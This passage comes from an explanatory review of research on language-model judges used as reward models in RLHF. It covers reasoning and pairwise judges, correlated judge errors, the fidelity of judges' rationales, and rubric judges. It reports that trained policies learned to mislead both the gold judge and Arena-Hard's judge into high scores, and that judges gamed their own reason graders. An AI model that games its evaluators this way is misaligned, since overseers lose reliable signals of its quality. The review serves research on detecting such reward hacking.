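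The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. They raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter judge that had not been fine-tuned from 41.73 to 60.90, but fine-tuning had already achieved most of what they could add. Because the gold judge wrote each rubric without seeing a response, a rubric can list what a good answer should contain but, unlike a reasoning transcript, does not show how the gold judge assesses a particular answer.

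Reasoning before scoring was not enough to prevent reward hacking either. The two judges trained by GRPO without distillation did this, but their policies hacked the reward much as those trained with non-reasoning judges had. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason before scoring, quickly gave its policies higher rewards, but their scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement. The best judges' success depended on learning from the gold judge's reasoning.

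The team varied the amount of reasoning by setting gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort and training an 8-billion-parameter judge on its reasoning at each level. The judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per response, respectively. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner and showed more reward hacking. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge were stronger, especially those starting from Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained with the high-effort judge.

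The low-effort judge may be weaker partly because it had less data. The team kept only examples where the gold judge reached the same decision as it had at high effort, which left about 125,000 for the low-effort judge and 165,000 for the medium-effort judge. The high-effort judge had 164,000, so the comparison between medium and high effort is fairer.

### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

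The team also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two responses. Fine-tuning raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge's choices from 79.8% to 90.0%, and the reasoning judge's from 85.0% to 94.8%.

The team set each response's GRPO reward to the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7. This works even when the judge's preferences are cyclic. However, every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half and cannot show whether the policy is improving. The team instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

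Because of all these comparisons, training took about six times as long as with scores, and the team tried it with only the Llama policy. As before, the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, and the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly.

### High scores on Arena-Hard

Results on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard 2.0, seemed to confirm the success of the reasoning judges. The benchmark has 500 difficult prompts, many on software or mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts. A judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model and chooses among five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. The baseline is o3-mini for the difficult prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing, according to *JudgeArena* (2026).

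*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that the benchmark's code uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, while its documentation gives Gemini 2.5 with style control (the adjustment for length and formatting) as the official configuration. The Meta and Yale team used GPT-4.1. The table gives style-controlled scores in per cent, where 50 means equal to the baseline.

| Model | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
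|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 86.8 | 92.4 |
| Llama 8B policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama 8B policy, scoring reasoning judge (4B) | 39.1 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 8.2 | 36.4 |

The policy trained with the pairwise judge scored within 2 points of o3, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, on both sets of prompts. It also scored far above a Llama model almost nine times its size. This result is suspicious because an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to catch up with o3 by learning to satisfy a judge of the same size.

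When the researchers read the responses, they found that the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead both the gold judge and Arena-Hard's judge instead of answering well.

Style control lowered the pairwise policy's score on difficult prompts from 97.2 to 86.2, but that was still level with o3, so it did not reveal the problem.

Earlier work had already given reason to doubt how far such scores depend on the answers' content. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) varied the design of the original Arena-Hard with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that changing the questions had little effect on the ranking of models. This may be partly because good models are good at most things, but a judge influenced mainly by the answers' general style would produce the same result.

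### What remains of the case for reasoning judges

The gold-score curves show that the two kinds of judge led to different failures, but they no longer support the claim that reasoning judges make policies better. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited errors that the gold judge did not share, so its scores fell and a developer watching them would have known to stop. Policies trained with the best reasoning judges exploited errors that the gold judge did share, which is more dangerous in practice because the score meant to detect the failure rises.

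Distillation may explain the difference, because a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses. The researchers draw a more favourable conclusion, that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning matters more than supervision of its final scores. Both could be true, since a distilled judge could assess ordinary responses better and still share the gold judge's weaknesses. But imitation cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also misled and supplied none of the training reasoning.

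Reasoning judges may still have some advantage. The long slow phase before the gold scores rose steeply suggests that their easily exploited errors were harder to find than those of non-reasoning judges, and the policies may have improved during that phase. Testing whether they did would require blind human ratings of responses from before and after the steep rise.

In the stories experiment by Raychev and colleagues, verdict-only judges usually trained the higher-rated policies, which seems to contradict these results. The judges' training makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges with GRPO alone. The Meta and Yale team did much the same for its judges without distillation, which also failed. Raychev and colleagues also had no reasoning to distil from their gold judge, because it gave only verdicts.

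In both experiments, the gold judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained with the judges most similar to it. The reasoning gold judge rated policies higher when their judges had learned its reasoning, while policies from verdict-only judges usually did better with the verdict-only gold judge. This could be a coincidence, since the experiments also differed in task and training algorithm. But it is what one would expect if each ranking partly measured preferences the judges shared rather than policy quality. Having each gold judge rate the other experiment's policies would help test this.

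The stories experiment also suggests that training against a reasoning judge can stop improving a stronger policy sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, while that of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked higher but earlier, at about step 130. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with verdict-only judges.

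*Echo-N1* (2025), which trained policies for empathetic conversation, offers more favourable evidence. Training was stable with a generative reward model, while a scalar baseline suffered severe reward hacking. However, one sign of this stability was steadily growing reward, and in the Meta and Yale experiment the rewards from the training judges also grew steadily while the gold scores collapsed.

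### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

Agreement between a training judge and a gold judge, or between a gold judge and GPT-4.1, would be strong evidence that both are right if their errors were independent. If two judges each choose the worse of two responses 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of pairs and both are right on 81%, so about 1.2% of their agreements are wrong.

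Real judges make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between models from one provider (0.40). With a correlation of 0.42, both judges in the example would be wrong on 4.8% of pairs (0.01 + 0.42 × 0.09). When they agree, they would be wrong 5.3% of the time, more than four times as often as independent judges.

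Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

The errors of the ten judges in the main panel had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, but its errors had a correlation of 0.56, so it was equivalent to only 1.4. These equivalent numbers of judges describe how much averaging reduces random variation in a panel's error rate, but they do not predict how often a majority vote is right.

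Two other studies also found signs that judges share errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one natural language inference dataset. Fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges' errors were independent, though some of the items may be hard or badly labelled. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, a shared way of reading the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

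A judge can also share errors with the model it assesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. In RLHF, the policy is often smaller than the judge and sometimes from the same family, as with the Qwen3 policy in the Meta and Yale experiment.

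All these correlations come from responses that no one had optimised against a judge. Two judges may rarely make the same error on ordinary text, but policy training can lead the policy to write mostly text that triggers that error in both. Adding a different kind of judge may help. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three leading models from different providers.

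## Judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason

A judge that agrees with a human label may have picked the right response for a reason that would fail on other responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly because they froze. One response offers sympathy and a short bulleted list of ways to recover. The other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala that tells the user to practise more. The judge rightly prefers the first, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. If that is how the judge decides, a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to write lists.

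In February 2026, two teams measured how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and trained judges to give better reasons. Lai and colleagues, from StepFun and Tsinghua University, graded each explanation as a whole. A team at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory matched the judge's reasons to people's one at a time.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy twice with PPO, once with RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning reward model, as the judge and once with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. The two judges had scored almost the same on three sets of response pairs. HelpSteer3 contains expert preferences with written reasons, on general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench with new prompts written by people. PPE-Preference contains votes from users of a public site for comparing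 chatbots. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| Spurious correctness | RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Fidelity score | RRM-32B | 30.6 | 56.0 | 24.5 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 70.2 | 41.1 |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The policy's average score on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

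Label accuracy is ordinary pairwise accuracy. Spurious correctness is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose stated reasons do not match the reference reasons. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right, so

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, fidelity is 74.7 × (1 − 0.59) = 30.6 for RRM-32B and 74.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 44.5 for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B scores 0.6 points higher than Qwen3-14B on accuracy but about 14 points lower on fidelity.

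Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the judge's reasons matched a reference explanation. It picked out the factors in the reference that had settled the comparison and checked whether the judge had named them. The judge failed if it cited tone when the reference cited a calculation error, or if its only reason was that one response was "more detailed".

The two judges differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so this comparison alone can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Training the same model in two ways is a better test.

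### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Lai and colleagues used PPO to train judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the baseline, a judge earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. In R-Align, it earned 1 only if the verdict was correct and a grader accepted its reasons. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to call at every training step, so gpt-oss-120b graded the reasons.

Suppose a judge writes eight assessments of one pair, six of them reach the correct verdict, and the grader accepts the reasons in three of those six. The baseline rewards all six equally, while R-Align rewards only the three with accepted reasons and treats the other three as if their verdicts were wrong.

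The table shows accuracy on HelpSteer3 and spurious correctness on all three datasets, in per cent.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
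| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the larger judge slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, but its reasons got worse on every dataset. Its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5 to 40.1, while R-Align raised it to 54.0. The smaller judge's reasons changed little under verdict-only training.

R-Align's judges were also trained with more information than the baseline judges, which had only the labels. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every training pair, and the grader's decisions conveyed some of the information in those explanations. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning from a much stronger model, as with the distilled judges in Meta and Yale's experiment.

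### What happened to the policies

Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The judge compared every response with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. A response also earned −1 if it was more than 60% longer than a short fixed answer or more than 40% longer than a long one. This blocked the most common form of reward hacking with every judge.

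The reported scores cover eight benchmarks. A program can check the answers on five: two sets of competition mathematics, a science test, a coding test and a test of following precise instructions. Language models grade the other three, including Arena-Hard. The table averages the two groups separately.

| Judge used in training | All eight | Five with checkable answers | Three graded by a model |
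|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, no further training | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdict only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, no further training | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdict only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Policies trained with R-Align's judges did better than those trained with verdict-only judges on both groups of tests and at both sizes. This includes the tests with checkable answers, which a policy can't pass by writing answers that only seem right to a grader.

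But every policy scored lower on the checkable tests than before training. R-Align mainly made these drops smaller, and at 8 billion parameters the judge with no further training led to even smaller drops. All of the net improvement came from the tests that language models grade, and policies in Meta and Yale's experiment had learned to mislead Arena-Hard's judge. Lai and colleagues report one score per benchmark for each judge and no spread across training seeds, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

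They also tested how well each measure of a judge predicted the average score of the policy trained with that judge. The first two rows below give their reported correlations, which cover the six judges in the last table and RRM-32B. The other two rows are recalculated from their published scores without RRM-32B.

| Measure of the judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, with RRM-32B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
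| Accuracy, with RRM-32B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Fidelity predicted the outcome better than accuracy did, but the claim that accuracy is a poor predictor of the resulting policy depends almost entirely on one judge. Among the other six, accuracy on HelpSteer3 predicted the outcome nearly as well as fidelity did.

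The correlation is also based on only six or seven judges, and they are not independent, since six of them are versions of two models. R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge has both the highest fidelity on every dataset and the best policy, so any other benefit of its training would also be counted as evidence for fidelity.

### Matching reasons one at a time

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe the Qwen team's more detailed measure, rationale consistency. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into three to seven separate, specific points per pair. The judge lists up to five reasons in order of importance, and another language model scores how well each reason covers each human point, from 0 to 1. Reasons are then matched to points to give the highest possible total score, with each reason counting towards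 only one point. Rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of human points, averaged over all pairs.

The one-to-one rule prevents a vague reason from getting credit for matching several human reasons. For example, if people gave three reasons and the judge gave one general remark that half covers each of them, the judge would score 1.5/3 = 0.5 without the rule, but only 0.5/3, or about 0.17, with it, because the remark counts once.

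In one of the team's examples, a user wants adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotators chose the second of two responses. They noted that the first omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second omits the words "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second response. o3 made three of the annotators' four points. o3-mini made none of them, and praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that labelled the adverts as under 100 characters. A policy could get the same praise by adding that heading and ignoring the limit.

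The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues call reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Their measurements show shallow or mistaken reasons, which don't require pretence.

The score is more useful for comparing judges than for measuring how often one of them reasons badly. A judge can notice a real fault that no annotator mentioned, and the limit of five reasons leaves some human points uncovered whenever there are six or seven. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong.

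### How reasons decay when only the verdict counts

The Qwen team trained judges with GRPO under two rewards. One was the same verdict-only reward as in R-Align's baseline. The other multiplied that by a score for the reasons, called average precision:

score = (sum, over each reason that matches a human point, of the share of reasons up to that position that match) / (number of human points)

Suppose the annotators made three points and the judge lists four reasons. If the judge's first and third reasons match the annotators' points, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. If its third and fourth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/3 = 0.28. The score is higher when the judge finds the annotators' points and lists them first, but it is zero if the verdict is wrong.

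During training, both judges learned to pick the preferred response about equally well, but their reasons diverged. The table shows rationale consistency on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, and on 207 creative-writing pairs that other people annotated.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

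On creative writing, rewarding the reasons prevented the decline but improved on the original judge by only 0.014, compared with 0.121 on HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as generalising across domains, which overstates the small gain on creative writing.

Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label the faults in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% of reasons before training to 62% after training with the verdict-only reward. They suggest that the judge often chose a winner first and then praised it. With the combined reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%, but this is weak evidence that the judge's comparisons improved. GPT-5 had been told to keep only points about faults when it split up the HelpSteer3 comments. Praise could rarely match such a point, so the combined reward favoured dropping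 it whether or not the comparisons improved.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with a different kind of judge. In *RIGHTDIFF*, they trained a judge to list the differences between two responses, mark which ones matter, turn those into criteria and then choose. Further training that rewarded only the verdict raised spurious correctness from 11.5% to 21.6%. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where style can conflict with correctness. When the reward also required the stated differences to match reference differences, spurious correctness fell to 5.1% and accuracy rose on both tests.

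A reward for the verdict alone does little to prevent this decline. If careful checking led to the right verdict 76% of the time and judging by style did so 74% of the time, a reward of 1 for each right verdict would average 0.76 and 0.74, a difference that could easily be too small to affect training. If a grader accepted the reasons behind 80% of the right verdicts from careful checking and 20% of those from judging by style, giving the reward only when the reasons were also accepted would lower the averages to 0.61 and 0.15.

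This example explains why nothing protects good reasons, but not why they get worse instead of drifting in either direction. Wang and colleagues think the judge replaces laborious checks with easier cues. That is plausible, though their verdict-only reward did not penalise the judge for writing more.

### Results from policies trained with the new judges

The combined reward also made verdicts more accurate. The Qwen team's larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% after verdict-only training. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct, it scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7%. These gains matter because the policy learns only from the verdicts, so better reasons can help it only if they change the verdicts on the responses it writes.

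RM-Bench might also have given some warning about RRM-32B. In the Qwen team's table, RRM-32B scores 73.1% on RM-Bench, while their verdict-only Qwen3-14B judge scores 83.6%. The comparison is indirect because the table doesn't include the untrained Qwen3-14B that Lai and colleagues used. Still, RM-Bench may detect some of the same weaknesses as checking a judge's reasons would, without needing reference explanations.

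Wang and colleagues used both versions of the larger judge to train a policy with GRPO, starting from a lightly fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model. They report Arena-Hard 2.0 scores as percentages with confidence intervals.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.6 (11.0 to 13.9) | 41.1 (38.8 to 43.3) |
| Judge trained on verdicts only | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.0 (60.3 to 63.6) |
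| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.1 (67.5 to 71.0) |

The advantage on creative writing is clear, since the intervals are far apart. On the hard prompts the intervals overlap, so the 2-point advantage could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often have requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a strict word limit, and that a judge trained to name specific faults is more likely to enforce them.

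These intervals don't cover differences between training runs, and the team reports only one policy for each judge. The runs also lasted 90 steps, whereas Meta and Yale's policies learned a style that misled the judge only after 700 or more. The Qwen team's result suggests that rewarding a judge's reasons makes it a better judge early in policy training, but it can't show that the judge would stay reliable in a longer run.

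Chen and colleagues' policy results are weaker evidence on whether reasons matter. They used their judge to choose preferred and rejected responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on those pairs with DPO. The policy scored 56.4% on Arena-Hard and a length-corrected 42.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.1% and 41.5% when a Skywork scalar reward model chose the pairs. The scalar model gives no reasons, yet the policy trained on its pairs scored within about a point. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with the verdict-only version of their judge, which would have isolated the effect of the reasons. DPO on pairs chosen in advance also gives a policy little chance to learn to exploit a judge's errors.

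### Who grades the reasons

Rewarding a judge's reasons requires a grader, which is also a language model, and Chen and colleagues found that their judge could exploit it. They normally counted only as many of the judge's claims as there were reference points. Without that limit, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1, presumably because a longer list was more likely to contain a match. When they added the scores for reasons and verdict instead of multiplying them, spurious correctness was 10.2%, twice as high as with the normal reward, because a judge could earn credit for plausible comments even after choosing the wrong response. When the Qwen team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

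The measurements have a similar weakness, because in *R-Align* Gemini 3 Pro both wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided which judges' reasons matched them. It also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two datasets. On PPE, its verdicts were less accurate than Qwen3-14B's (62.7% against 65.2%), but its fidelity score was higher (61.6 against 41.1). Gemini may well give better reasons, but it would also score well if it only repeated the reasons it had put in the reference explanations.

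Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grading of explanations with people's grading on 53 HelpSteer3 cases and report an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of explanations Gemini accepted that people also accepted with the share of explanations people accepted that Gemini also accepted. If people accepted 60% of the explanations, a grader that accepted every one would score 0.75. The result is good, but it covers few cases and only one judge's explanations.

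The reference reasons are another weak point. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini was given the label and had to explain why the preferred response was better. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting. On PPE, where most judges agree with the label only about 65% of the time, some labels probably reflect taste or careless votes. Gemini had to justify those too, so a judge could fail for giving a more accurate reason. HelpSteer3 is safer because its references summarise comments that annotators wrote themselves. Chen and colleagues hid the label from the model that wrote their training explanations, then discarded explanations with the wrong verdict. This avoids explanations written to fit a label, though one that reached the right verdict by luck can still pass the filter.

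A sound reason may also differ from the reference. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models tend to converge on the reference reasons, with GPT-5's reasoning version at 11.7% spurious correctness on HelpSteer3. But strong models also share errors in their verdicts, and they may share habits of explanation. More reasoning does not always bring a judge closer to the reference. Contrary to the trend Lai and colleagues describe, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher spurious correctness than the ordinary version on all three datasets.

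*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to grade a judge's reasons without reference explanations. The method, DeCert, checks whether the responses support each claim in the explanation, whether the explanation covers the important differences between the responses, and whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so that a low score on one check reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

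In the same framework, a Qwen3-8B judge trained with DeCert scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, against 73.5% for one trained only on verdicts from the same data. Sun and colleagues also retested R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge, which scored 72.8%, slightly below their own verdict-only judge. The two were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of R-Align's reward, but it shows that supervising reasons doesn't guarantee an advantage on unfamiliar pairs. DeCert still relies on language models to find the important differences, and their mistakes carry over into its scores. *C2-Faith* (2026) plants errors and gaps in written reasoning to test whether models can find them, and reports that the best judge varies with the task.

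### Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

All these methods assess the text of an explanation. A judge could prefer a response because it is longer and still write an excellent explanation for its verdict. The judge's spurious correctness would be low, but a policy could raise its reward by writing longer responses.

One way to test for this is to change something that should not affect the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program. They kept the summaries the same but showed the true source labels, hid them, swapped them or replaced them with meaningless badges. Verdicts and explanations often shifted towards the labels, whereas a judge that relied only on the text would have given the same verdict and much the same explanation every time. Explanations could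 shift even when the verdict did not, so a judge may adapt its reasons to a cue that did not change its choice.

Judges became more consistent when they had to write notes quoting the source, then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes. This test detects reliance only on the cue that the researchers vary, so a judge that ignores the labels may still decide by length.

Another approach is to interfere with the explanation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) does this with a masked diffusion model that checks factual claims. Such a model fills in a text's missing words over several steps and need not work from left to right. When the researchers locked in an incorrect verdict and left the justification blank, the model still wrote a justification for the correct answer in 44% of cases. In a separate test, the verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification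 the model received. But in normal use, the model usually settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. The justification could then reinforce or change that verdict.

The judges in *R-Align* and the Qwen team's study generate text from left to right and give the verdict last, so they may behave differently. If altering the decisive reason rarely changed their verdicts, those verdicts would depend on something other than the stated reasons. Rewarding better reasons would then give little protection against a policy that learned to exploit that other factor.

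## Rubric judges: the order of critique and verdict, repeatability and tied scores

A judge's written explanation cannot influence its verdict if the verdict comes first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at ShanghaiTech University and the research institute BIGAI trained policies with judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. They also varied the judges' scoring scale and how many criteria each judge checked at once.

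### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, with a weight for each criterion. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days (weight 5)
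- explains how to prevent dehydration (weight 3)
- recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children (weight −4)

A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 8/8 = 1. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5. A wrong verdict on the doctor criterion alone would change the reward by 5/8, or about 0.63.

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, with eight responses per prompt, to train two Qwen policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b, used without further training. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the trained policies against rubrics on two test sets per subject. Two policies, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons of each pair of methods. These are not fully independent, because each trained policy was tested on two of the sets.

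### Measuring repeatability, consistency and ties

To measure repeatability, the team had a judge assess the same response against the same criterion five times and counted how many of the ten pairs of verdicts agreed. Four "true" verdicts and one "false" give six agreeing pairs, or 60%. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would agree 50% of the time on average.

They also tested whether changing the decision rule changed the verdicts. A strict instruction told the judge to accept only what the response stated directly, and a lax one let it accept what the response reasonably implied. Robustness is the share of verdicts that stayed the same under the strict, normal and lax instructions. A high score is not always good, since a judge that ignored the instructions would score 100%.

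gpt-oss-120b assessed critique–verdict consistency by checking whether each critique supported its verdict. Like other checks of a judge's text, this doesn't show that the critique caused the verdict.

A judge that marked every criterion as met would be perfectly repeatable but useless for training, because every response would get the same reward. Two further measures detect this problem. The tie rate is the share of a group's response pairs in which both responses get the same reward, and the uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all responses get the same reward.

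Suppose six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal responses form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%. GRPO can still learn from the group because the scores differ. The advantages are 0.44 for each of the six, −0.27 for the response at 0.6 and −2.40 for the response at 0. Training will mostly discourage the worst response, and the tied scores provide no information about which of the six is best.

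### Critique before, after or not at all

Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest-scoring policy in 12 of the 16 settings, including two ties for first place. Giving the critique first and giving only the verdict each led in three settings, also counting ties. The table shows the published test scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over both policies and all four test sets, and the average tie rate over the first 80 training steps of one run per setting.

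| Judge | Output | Test score | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Critique, then verdict | 34.1 | 33% |
| | Verdict only | 34.9 | 40% |
| | Verdict, then critique | 35.9 | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Critique, then verdict | 35.2 | 32% |
| | Verdict only | 35.0 | 41% |
| | Verdict, then critique | 35.3 | 31% |

The order made a clear difference mostly with the weaker judge, which has 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues report each score's standard deviation over repeated runs, and in six of the 16 settings the scores for the two orders differed by more than twice the larger standard deviation. Five of these, all with the weaker judge, favoured giving the verdict first. The sixth, with gpt-oss-20b, favoured giving the critique first. Several of the 12 wins were tiny, such as 26.1 against 26.0, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5.

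Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. Suppose a response tells the parent to "get it checked" if the fever continues into a fourth day. A weak judge might begin its critique by writing that the response never mentions a doctor. It would then most likely answer "false", even if it would have answered "true" without writing a critique first.

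The judges' errors fit this explanation. Judges that gave the verdict first accepted more criteria that the response met, but also more that it did not meet. However, the same pattern would appear if giving the verdict first simply made judges more lenient. Editing the false statement out of a critique and asking for the verdict again would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result seems to conflict with Mahan and colleagues' finding that an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge was much more accurate when asked to explain first. The difference in tasks may explain this. Their judge had to compare two whole responses, which can take several steps of reasoning, whereas many rubric criteria only require checking whether a response mentions something. Writing an analysis first helps less with such a check and can still introduce a mistake.

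Asking the judge for only a verdict was the most repeatable method, while asking for the verdict before the critique was the most robust to changes in the decision rule in seven of eight settings. The verdict-first method also had the highest accuracy in five of the eight, measured against the majority verdict of three larger models.

A critique written after the verdict can't have improved it, so any advantage over giving the verdict alone must come from the prompt. The verdict-only prompt told the judge to leave the explanation blank, while the verdict-first prompt told it that a brief justification would follow. A developer could therefore use the verdict-first prompt, stop the judge after its verdict, and get the same reward without generating the critique.

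Results with a larger policy support giving the verdict first less strongly than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both policy and judge, and conclude that giving the verdict first is still generally preferable because it won on three of four test sets. It won by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 points but lost on the fourth by 3.5, so giving the critique first had the higher average. They report the best scores from each run, without standard deviations.

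### Ratings and batches of criteria

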